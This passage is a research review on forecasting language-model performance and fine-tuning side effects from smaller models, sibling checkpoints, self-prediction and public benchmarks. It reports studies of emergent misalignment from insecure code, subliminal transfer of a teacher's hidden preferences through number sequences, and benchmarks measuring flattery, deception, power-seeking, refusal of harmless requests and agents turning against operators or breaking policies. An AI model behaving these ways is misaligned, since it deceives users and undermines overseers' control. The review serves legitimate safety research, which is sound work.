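Forecasts of task scores are much less dependable than forecasts of loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites one finding that only a minority of scaling laws for tasks extrapolate reliably, and another that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in what they can do. The second finding means that even an accurate loss forecast may not give an accurate forecast of task scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how accuracy rises steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or even falls on others. Across 66 tasks, S-shaped curves had an average error of 3.56%, and a neural network trained on the histories of many models reduced it to 1.99%. But the network also used each model's accuracy from earlier in training, which a forecaster with only a ladder of smaller models would lack.

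The errors are largest when the small models score close to zero, because there is then almost no trend to extend. To get round this, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier instead of the models larger. They revealed part of a worked solution to each problem, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token, and varied the amount of help. Accuracy rose smoothly with help, even for models that failed without any, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. They could therefore fit a single curve to both:

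accuracy = S-curve of (β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm of compute (or of the number of weights), H is the amount of help, and the three β constants come from the small models. The full version also has constants for the lowest and highest accuracy. Entering the target's compute and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the target.

Delphi's largest model gets 25.9% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems right. A standard curve fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute missed this by 13 points, and adding models with up to a tenth of its compute only reduced the error to 12. The version with hints came within 3 points using the smaller set. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard method's worst prediction, based on two small models, was close to 100% for a model that scored 12%.

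This makes a ladder of weak models more useful as a proxy than their scores would suggest, but only under certain conditions. The Delphi forecasts averaged the results of three runs for most model sizes. With a single run at each size, their average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem. Such solutions are easy to find for arithmetic, but it is less clear what would count as one when the question is whether a model will go along with a fraudulent request. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety tests.

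In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) report that the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights on a set of competition mathematics problems was so noisy that it appeared to fall as training continued, while larger models steadily improved. Instead of scoring the small model's answers, they therefore had a leading AI model write out its reasoning for each problem and measured the probability the small model assigned to each token. They gave more weight to tokens that the leading model was confident about, so that steps in the argument would count for more than formatting. Using models with under 100 million weights, this method correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better model with 1.2 billion weights for 80.8% of pairs. It needed at least 100 times less compute than the best alternative they tried.

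Koh and colleagues also used the 1-billion-weight model to predict the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion weights on six reasoning benchmarks, with average errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points. But they first fitted the relationship between the small and large models using the large model's own scores at other stages of its training. A forecaster without access to the target would have to use a relationship fitted to an earlier pair of models. Koh and colleagues tested this on one further dataset, with a target of 7 billion weights, and the errors were still low. That result is encouraging, but one dataset doesn't establish how often the method will work.

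### Whether small results carry over

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) adapts four tests that social scientists apply to research results. Suppose a developer trains small models with and without extra mathematical text, and the models trained with it score higher on a reasoning benchmark. The result has statistical validity if the difference is larger than chance variation between runs, and internal validity if the extra text caused it. It has external validity if the effect would also appear in the large model, and construct validity if the benchmark measures reasoning.

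Small runs do well on the first two, since a developer has enough compute to repeat them and to change one thing at a time. External validity is their main weakness. König and colleagues argue that no number of small runs can show that a result holds at a larger scale, and that finding out requires training larger models. They cite a model with 67 billion weights whose performance its developers predicted accurately from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But they also cite several studies in which scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Measuring loss instead of accuracy also threatens construct validity, because the two may not change together.

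In a prediction test, forecasters can check their extrapolation against the large model only after they have submitted an answer. A developer that has already built several large models with one training recipe can check how well its earlier ladders of smaller models predicted the large ones. If those predictions were accurate and little has changed since, it has good reason to trust the next extrapolation. Past success is weaker evidence if the developer has changed the data or training method.

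On current evidence, a ladder of small models predicts pretraining loss well for a fixed recipe. It can also rank datasets well if the experimenter chooses the measure and learning rate carefully. Prediction tests would not normally cover either of these. Scores on individual tasks range from easy to predict to practically unpredictable, and a forecaster may not know in advance which kind they face. Abilities that the small models lack are obviously hard to predict this way.

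There is even less evidence on harmful or unwanted behaviour. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) follows 255 small models and finds that risky behaviours related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial ones did not, so a forecaster can't apply one trend to all of them. Most of the other studies measure knowledge, reasoning or coding in models that have had only pretraining. Delphi's models, for example, have no training in following instructions or refusing harmful requests. Koh and colleagues found that their small model still predicted reasoning scores after the large one had been fine-tuned on example answers, but this is little evidence about refusals. Whether a model helps with a fraudulent email depends heavily on its post-training, so a forecaster would have to post-train the small copies as well.

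## Weaker models fine-tuned on the same data

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on their own dataset. To predict how this will change the target model, a forecaster can first fine-tune weaker models on the same dataset and observe how they change.

Fine-tuning can change a model in surprising ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of fine-tuning questions published by Chen and colleagues in September 2026, is the largest test of whether weaker models help to predict such effects.

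### How the benchmark works

The questions cover 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including flattery, deception, power-seeking and refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune every model on every dataset, so there are just over 5,000 questions instead of the possible 8,704.

Ten of the datasets each show one failing in one subject, such as business advice that praises bad plans or medical answers with invented statistics. Six contain correct answers on harmless topics such as astronomy. The other 16 are samples of two real post-training datasets, and most have flawed answers mixed in at rates of 10% to 50%.

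To measure a failure mode, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, exactly one of which shows the failure. In one question, a user suggests that putting all their savings into high-risk investments would be smart, and the flattering answer is to agree enthusiastically. They asked the model each question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after, and recorded how often it chose the bad answer.

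The outcome is a yes if the rise passes two checks. It must be statistically significant across the 200 questions, and it must exceed a threshold:

threshold = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model after fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets. K is a multiplier chosen for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless runs cross the threshold. Suppose harmless fine-tuning raises a model's rate of flattery by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 3. The threshold is then 1.1 points, so a rise from 3% to 5% counts as a yes but a rise from 3% to 4% doesn't. Models that barely change on harmless data have thresholds close to zero, so a yes can mean a very small effect. Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of the yeses were rises of less than one point.

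For the test set, Chen and colleagues held out nine datasets and the five models that scored highest on a general index of capability: Qwen3.6-27B, Nemotron-3 Super, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B. Each of the 426 test questions pairs one of these models with one of these datasets, and the answer to 95 of the questions is yes. This setup imitates the situation of a developer who has results from existing models and must forecast those of a stronger one. However, the held-out models are weaker than the AI models that made the forecasts, so the benchmark provides little evidence about forecasting a model more capable than the forecaster.

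### What the weaker models' results add

Three leading AI models first made forecasts from a description of the target and 100 examples from the dataset, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64. Chen and colleagues then gave them a table of results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset. For each weaker model, the table listed the rate of bad answers before and after fine-tuning, the change, and whether the change counted as a yes. With the table, the forecasters' AUROCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.76.

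Chen and colleagues varied the number of weaker models in the table from zero to eleven. Most of the gain came from the first, and beyond about seven the forecasts became slightly worse. The first model plausibly helped most because datasets that cause one failure mode usually cause several, so a single run already shows whether a dataset is broadly harmful. If this holds elsewhere, limiting forecasters to one proxy instead of eleven would remove little of the advantage.

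Part of the gain may not depend on fine-tuning the weaker models on the same data. Some failure modes arise much more easily than others, and a forecast based only on how often each one arose in weaker models fine-tuned on other datasets scored 0.713. That is nearly as high as the AI forecasters scored with the table, and they could have learned some of the same information from the table.

Chen and colleagues also tested a baseline that mechanically copies the weaker models, predicting a yes when more than half of the 12 had a yes for the same dataset and failure mode. It did worse than their purpose-built system on AUROC, Brier score and accuracy, although that system saw no results from the dataset in question.

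### A forecaster that reads the training data

The purpose-built system, which Chen and colleagues call the decomposed forecaster, scored 0.801. It starts with GPT-5, which examines 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a report of up to 200 words on any bad habits they might teach. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, uses the report to score from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. A formula then combines four inputs:

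probability of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate + 2.40 × spillover − 0.50 × coherence − 0.19 × prior tendency

Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average. The table describes each input and gives the AUROC on the test questions after Chen and colleagues removed that input and refitted the formula. With all four inputs, the AUROC in this comparison was 0.797.

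| Input | What it measures | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often the failure mode arose in weaker models fine-tuned on other datasets | 0.655 |
| Spillover | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode | 0.809 |
| Coherence | How coherently the data push towards this failure mode | 0.802 |
| Prior tendency | How often the target chose the bad answer before fine-tuning | 0.782 |

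The forecast is 12% when every input is average. It rises to 48% when the dataset is one standard deviation above average on both spillover and coherence, and to 71% when the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average. Spillover and coherence are almost duplicates, which is why removing either does no harm and why coherence has an odd negative weight. Removing both leaves the system with no input from the dataset and lowers the AUROC to 0.736.

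### Whether the winner is free of proxies

The decomposed forecaster does not copy any result, but it still relies on weaker models. Its base rates come from how 12 weaker models answered the same multiple-choice questions after other fine-tuning. Removing these base rates lowers AUROC by 0.09 on the questions used to fit the formula, and by considerably more on the test questions, as the table shows. The weights in the formula also come from 154 fine-tuning runs of those models.

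A base rate is closer to general experience than to proxy simulation, because it is the same for every dataset. A developer can use it to tell that flattery is more common than sabotage, but not which dataset will cause flattery. When Chen and colleagues compared only questions about the same failure mode, the base rate alone scored 0.500. Adding the target's prior tendency raised the score to 0.700, and reading the data raised it to about 0.80.

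On questions about a single dataset, however, where the forecaster has to say which failure modes will arise, reading the data barely changed the system's score, which was 0.841 without it and 0.842 with it. An administrator who wants to reward studying the training data should therefore ask about the same failure mode across many datasets, and could give every forecaster the base rates so that knowing them is not an advantage.

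The decomposed forecaster is also weak evidence of understanding because only the prior tendency depends on the target. In the example above, replacing the target with a model whose prior tendency is one standard deviation higher changes the forecast from 48% to 44%. Chen and colleagues accept that their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. A developer using a similar method could do well on such questions while knowing almost nothing specific to its own model.

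### What copying leaves out

To see what determines the outcomes, Chen and colleagues divided the variation in the weaker models' yes/no results into four shares. The failure mode accounted for 0.08, the dataset for 0.33 and the model for 0.19. The remaining 0.40 comes from particular combinations of model and dataset, together with noise. A simple case shows what such a combination looks like:

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
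|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No |
| Model B | No | Yes |

Each dataset harms a different one of the two models, so knowing how dangerous a dataset is in general, or how susceptible a model is, doesn't help predict which combinations cause harm. Using model A's results as forecasts for model B would be wrong for both datasets.

A rough calculation shows what this means for a copier. Another model's result on the same question shares the effects of the failure mode and the dataset, which make up 0.41 of the variation. If everything else is unrelated between the two models, their results have a correlation of 0.41. About 24.6% of these outcomes were yeses, so the chance that a copied answer is wrong is

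2 × 0.246 × 0.754 × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.22

Answering "no" every time would be wrong 24.6% of the time, so copying the proxy is only slightly more accurate. Copying gets a worse Brier score if the copier reports the proxy's results as certainties, at about 0.22 compared with about 0.19 for a constant forecast of 24.6%. But a copier who forecasts 56% after a yes and 15% after a no would score about 0.15. The Brier score therefore penalises copying only when the copier is overconfident, and a fixed adjustment avoids the penalty.

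These figures describe an average pair of models, and a proxy that closely resembles the target would probably do better. But Chen and colleagues calculated the shares on the same data they were describing, which tends to exaggerate the effects of the dataset and model. Some of the 0.40 is noise that no forecaster could predict.

Chance alone can change how a model generalises. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on the same insecure code, training each one twice with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. Two models became broadly misaligned both times, and three others did so only once. For those three, even a copy of the same model trained on the same data would not have reliably predicted the result.

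The two consistent cases were the only evidence that the data were reliably dangerous, and both involved models with over 200 billion weights. A forecaster who fine-tuned most of the smaller models on the insecure code would have seen no effect and wrongly expected none in the largest models. Misalignment also appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so a proxy run that stops early could miss it.

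Model size isn't a reliable guide either. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored their written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the largest possible rise in misbehaviour, the models' averages ranged from 0.565 for a Ministral model with 14 billion weights to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. The largest of the eight had 70 billion weights, well below the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects, so the two results don't conflict.

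Copying a result from another model in the same family can give a wrong forecast, as Qwen3.8-27B shows. Two older Qwen models, one smaller and one larger, averaged 0.236 and 0.197, so a forecaster relying on either would have predicted a problem that hardly appeared in Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning method, which trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. In Qwen3.8-27B, the additions reached the attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other, in only 16 of 64 layers. If this explanation is right, the forecaster needed to know how the method would affect this design. But Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they can't say how much the averages would vary between runs.

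### Forecasts with no new runs

A proxy's results are less useful if forecasters can predict almost as well by reasoning alone. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues) tested this in October 2026 with 288 ideas for changing small machine-learning programs, such as ones that identify toxic comments or estimate taxi fares. Three AI models proposed and implemented the ideas, half meant to improve the program's score and half to make it worse. Five leading AI models then predicted each new score from the original program, its score and the code change, without running anything.

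Bansal and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes using R², the share of variation that a straight line through the results accounts for. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Kimi K3 did worst, with 0.13 and 69%. Every model underestimated large changes. When the score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2 standard deviations.

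Copying the old score, an obvious stand-in for the new one, would have earned no credit here because it amounts to predicting no change every time. AlignmentForecastBench has the same advantage, since its questions are about the rise over the target's earlier rate. An administrator can remove the value of a known proxy result by scoring forecasts of the difference from it.

More reasoning helped the stronger models. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.49 at its highest. Accuracy varied by task, from an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so it isn't clear how much better a perfect forecaster could have done. They also used no language-model training runs, so the results may not extend to larger experiments.

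An earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), found that AI models needed training to make such forecasts. Wen and colleagues gave models pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which had performed better. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it was right for 77% of 1,585 new pairs. The untrained model was probably better than the 52% suggests, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Tossing a coin each time would score only 25%.

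On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority view of five experts. It scored 63.6% on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, but random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twelve. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat leading general-purpose ones at this kind of comparison.

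None of these forecasters ran a new experiment, but Wen and colleagues' system had learned from thousands of old ones and could look up others. Forecasting without any proxy results seems to be harder for misbehaviour than for ordinary performance. On a version of AlignmentForecastBench with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right 48.8% and 51.0% of the time without the extra signals. The studies are too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that the published record contains many more results on improving scores than on the side effects of fine-tuning. If so, developers will be most tempted to use proxies when predicting the behaviours that safety tests are meant to detect.

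### Small datasets and multiple-choice answers

All the fine-tuning in AlignmentForecastBench used about 1,000 written examples. Chen and colleagues did not test larger datasets or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The 426 test questions come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, so they are far from independent. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with randomly chosen held-out models and datasets, the decomposed forecaster's AUROC varied between 0.71 and 0.90. That range is much wider than the gap of about 0.04 between the decomposed forecaster and the best forecaster given a table of weaker models' results.

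Reading the data may work less well when the flaws are harder to see. Chen and colleagues screened their ten flawed datasets so that an AI safety reviewer would not flag the answers, but Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues have since collected thousands of datasets chosen because readers don't expect their effects (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026).

Choosing a bad answer from a list is also different from behaving badly in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real post-training dataset, then fine-tuned models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models they tested misbehaved less than when fine-tuned on the full dataset. Another AI model then held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated each conversation from 1 to 10 for worrying behaviour. The average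 was 2.91 with the suspect examples removed and 2.95 with the full dataset, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So a forecaster who predicts the multiple-choice results well, with or without proxies, may still be unable to predict what users will see.

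## Checkpoints, sibling models and the model itself

A developer may have a closer stand-in than a smaller or weaker model: a copy of the target from before the last round of fine-tuning, a sibling that began with the same weights, or the target itself. These can show effects that a smaller model would not, because some effects of training depend on the exact starting weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

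The clearest example is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A student model picks up a teacher's preference from number sequences, as in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version in which experimenters tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, and a student fine-tuned on the teacher's numbers sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights. A forecaster would therefore probably see nothing wrong after reading the numbers or fine-tuning a smaller model on them, but could see the effect by fine-tuning a second copy of the original student model.

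A simplified calculation explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start out identical, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount d. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where J is a matrix recording how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one training step to shrink the squared difference, its weights change by

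step = ηJᵀ(Jd)

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · step = η|Jd|²

which can't be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. A model with different starting weights has a different J, so copying the teacher's numbers need not make it any fonder of cats.

Tang and colleagues also measured how strongly a preference carried over. Among the Pythia runs with a clear effect, the student's probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, 6.0 points when they shared only their starting weights, and 1.9 points when one was a larger Pythia model than the other. A clear effect appeared in 47% of runs with shared starting weights but only 18% of runs between the two sizes. In this family, then, a sibling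 with the same starting weights was a closer match than a smaller model.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the model's activations, the values that pass between its layers as it processes text. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers produces nearly the same shift. Undoing this shift removed over half of the student's new preference. The shift affects both what the model writes about animals and which numbers it favours. The effect on numbers is peculiar to that model, so the same numbers don't correspond to a love of cats in another model.

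However, preferences sometimes pass between model families. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which this happened through ordinary prose, even after the experimenters had filtered it. In their own experiments, they found a more dependable method, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token. A preference for bears carried over in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built from another model passed on more of the preference than one built from the student's own base model. Shared starting weights therefore matter much more for some training methods than for others.

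Researchers also disagree about which details of training the effect needs. Blank and colleagues found that the effect did not appear with plain gradient descent, the simplest way of adjusting weights, but Tang and colleagues produced it by raising the learning rate. They also found it when they trained all the weights, so it doesn't depend on LoRA, a method that trains only small additions to the model. A forecaster who fine-tunes an identical copy with different settings could still wrongly conclude that a dataset is harmless.

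An early checkpoint can mislead in the same way. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment at 15 points in the training of several Pythia models. Transfer stayed weak for much of training and then rose sharply, at a different time in each model. Well before the rise, the teachers had learned their preferences almost perfectly, so testing for the preference itself would not have shown that the rise was coming.

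### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

While a model is still training, the early part of the run can serve as a stand-in for the end. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, from November 2026, tests this on 682 real training runs. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's loss or reward curve, along with its settings, a description and excerpts from its code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points, the last of them at the end of the run. The score compares its error with the error from assuming that the curve stays flat:

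skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value)

If repeating the last value has an average error of 0.10 and the forecast has an average error of 0.04, the skill is 0.6. The study tested 11 language models and eight other methods, including curve fitters, which use only the curve.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 150 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
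| Fine-tuning | 150 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 150 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 232 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

(The earlier finding that no AI forecaster beat the last recorded value comes from a separate part of this study, on the progress of AI research agents. On training runs, the best language models clearly did beat it.)

Loss curves are smooth enough that extending the curve predicts them nearly as well as reading the code does. Reward curves are noisier, and giving Claude Opus 5 the description and code raised its skill on them from 0.33 to 0.43. Nothing predicted failures well. Even when a run would fail within the next 2% of its planned length, the best language models separated it from healthy runs with an AUROC of only 0.73.

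Results from sibling runs made predictions much more accurate. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. A statistical predictor scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same experiment and 0.28 when it didn't. A developer with a large archive of similar runs therefore has a big advantage over an outsider, much of it from having close stand-ins.

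In one experiment in the study, the researchers trained 72 small models, some with a code change that froze part of the model after the 20% of training that forecasters could see. The forecasters therefore couldn't read the change's effect off the early curves. From a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the true figure was 0.116. These results look much more like knowledge of how training works than like proxy simulation.

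These forecasts all predict loss or reward, and a developer can infer little from either about whether a model will help with a fraudulent email. The developer could instead run the test evaluations on each checkpoint and extrapolate from the results, but that would be proxy simulation.

### Putting the training data in the prompt

A developer planning to fine-tune a model can also use the unmodified model as a stand-in for the fine-tuned one. The simplest way is to put some of the training examples in its prompt and then ask the test question. Language models pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, so this can imitate fine-tuning when the question resembles the examples.

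Putting the training examples in the unmodified model's prompt is a poor way to predict how the fine-tuned model will answer questions on other subjects. Suppose the training data consist of bad career advice and the test question is about investing. The fine-tuned model might recommend putting everything into the stock market, while the unmodified model, with the examples in its prompt, declines to give unethical advice. This is probably because fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every question, whereas the model can treat examples in a prompt as irrelevant. However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a paper by Afonin and colleagues reporting that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment.

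Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to close this gap by training a model to predict its own fine-tuning. They collected datasets of harmful advice on 100 subjects, such as careers, education and finance. For each pair of subjects they used, the training had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the first subject and record its answers to questions about the second.
2. Give the original model a few examples from the first subject and a question about the second.
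3. Train the original model to produce the answer that the fine-tuned copy gave.

The researchers trained on the 2,500 pairings of 50 subjects and tested on pairings that included at least one new subject. Another AI model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was, and the researchers compared the predicted ratings with the true ones. They also scored two proxy baselines made from fine-tuned models' real answers. One kept the test subject but mixed up the training subjects, and the other kept the training subject but mixed up the test subjects.

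With a 4-billion-weight model, the method beat both baselines and the untrained model on every type of new pairing, but with a 0.5-billion-weight model it did worse than both baselines. That failure is hard to interpret because the choice of training subject barely changed the smaller model's answers, so there was little to predict. The method also did well with a 14-billion-weight model on everyday beliefs and preferences, such as whether a dream job in art goes with creative ways of handling stress. But a person could guess many of these effects, and the researchers couldn't reproduce truly surprising ones in models of this size.

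Anyone who reports this model's answers is still using a proxy, because the model answers the test questions in place of its fine-tuned version. But the proxy had learned how training on one subject affects answers about another, and could apply this to new subjects.

### Asking the model about itself

A forecaster can also ask the target model what it would do. When Chen and colleagues put AlignmentForecastBench's questions to the target models, the AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The targets were weaker than the other AI forecasters in the study, so they may have done badly because they were poor forecasters in general rather than because they lacked self-knowledge.

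In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test that separates the two. They fine-tuned a model on examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. If the first model predicts itself better, it presumably has some information that the second lacks. The questions were simple, such as what the second character of an answer would be. Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 70B 36.6%.

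Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the answer's second character. If so, asking the target model to predict its answer to a test question in effect runs the test. This process would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character, which they couldn't compute before replying. Self-knowledge also didn't help with a behaviour closer to what safety tests measure, which was whether Llama 70B would change its answer under pressure from the user. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

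Later evidence is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two smaller models and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict it more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that such self-knowledge is possible on some tasks but not reliable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses another explanation, that models are better at predicting similar models, and each model is most similar to itself. If this is right, denying forecasters access to the target model will achieve little when they can question a close sibling.

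*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared these approaches across 12 models and nine tests of behaviours such as flattery, lying under pressure and breaking rules. The table shows the correlation between each kind of forecast and how often the target showed the behaviour in different situations, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
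|---|---|
| The target's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The target's behaviour on newly written, similar scenarios | 0.14 |
| The target's prediction about itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The target's prediction about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
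| Other models' behaviour on the exact test | 0.53 |

On average, running other models on the real test was far more informative than running the target on an imitation of it. An administrator who protects the target but publishes the questions therefore leaves the more informative method available. But in scenarios where an AI agent might turn against its operators, the target's behaviour on new scenarios was more informative (0.56 compared with 0.30). On one test of whether agents break the policies they were given, other models' behaviour did not help (−0.09).

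On tests of harmful behaviour, models' estimates from a description were also 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed its behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

### When a partial run counts as running the model

Some methods use the model's internal activity without letting it finish the test, or without finishing the training. One is the method from *From Data to Behavior*, which inserts a summary of the training data into the unmodified model. The summary is the average of the model's activations at the end of each training example, and the method adds it to the activations as the model answers the test questions:

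new activations = old activations + α × average from the training data

The number α sets the strength of the effect. The forecast for one dataset took 449 seconds on a single chip, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on four datasets that looked harmless but changed its preferences.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
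|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a real forecaster would have to choose α without knowing the outcome.

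This is proxy simulation even though nobody trains anything, because an altered copy of the model answers the test questions and the forecaster reports its answers.

Reading the target's activations before it answers is a harder case. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained networks to predict a model's average activations during an answer from its activations while reading the prompt. They used 500,000 prompts with four answers to each. Simple classifiers applied to the predicted activations could partly predict whether the answer would show behaviours such as deception. These classifiers did better than ones that used only the prompt activations, though sometimes only slightly.

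It makes more sense to count a run of the target model from when the test question enters it than from when an answer comes out. Once a language model has processed a question, it has already computed the probabilities for the first token of its answer. A forecaster who stops there could truthfully say that the target never produced an answer. But if the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, the forecaster can read the result from those probabilities. For longer answers, the run is only partly complete, but the target has started the test.

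Even that rule lets forecasters use sibling models. He and Jiralerspong found that activations from Qwen2.5, an older model, predicted the answer activations of Qwen3.5 and of Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own prompt activations did. A forecaster who had collected enough of the target's answers beforehand could therefore simulate it by proxy, giving the test questions only to the older model, which is a sibling of Qwen3.5 but unrelated to Gemma 4.

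The same tools can also test a theory. Blank and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning implies that a preference will carry over only if shifting the model's activations directly can produce it. Across 16 animals, the strength of the direct effect predicted how strongly students acquired the preference, and preferences for the four animals with no direct effect never carried over. Peacocks seemed to be an exception, because the direct effect was strong but the student hadn't learned the preference after two passes through the data, though it had after ten. A forecaster who relied only on the direct effect would have been wrong about the shorter run, but might have got both right by also knowing how quickly the student learns.

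## Reusing public benchmark results

Smaller copies, checkpoints and sibling models are only useful to a forecaster who can run them, but anyone can use published benchmark scores. If the target has scores on some benchmarks, and other models have scores on the benchmark being predicted, the forecaster can calculate an estimate of the target's missing score without training or running a model.

### Filling a gap in a score table

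Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The table has low rank if a few numbers for each model and a few for each benchmark are enough to reproduce it:

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ u₁(m)v₁(b) + u₂(m)v₂(b) + … + uᵣ(m)vᵣ(b)

The rank, r, is the number of terms. In a table of rank one, each model has a single number u, which acts as a measure of general ability, and each benchmark has a single number v, which is higher for easier benchmarks. Suppose the target and two older models have these scores:

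| | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Model B | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Target | 45% | 60% | ? |

Model B scores twice as high as model A on all three benchmarks, and the target scores 1.5 times as high as model A on the two it has taken. If u is 1 for model A, it is 2 for model B and 1.5 for the target, and the values of v for the three benchmarks are 30, 40 and 20. The forecast for the target's missing score is 1.5 × 20 = 30%.

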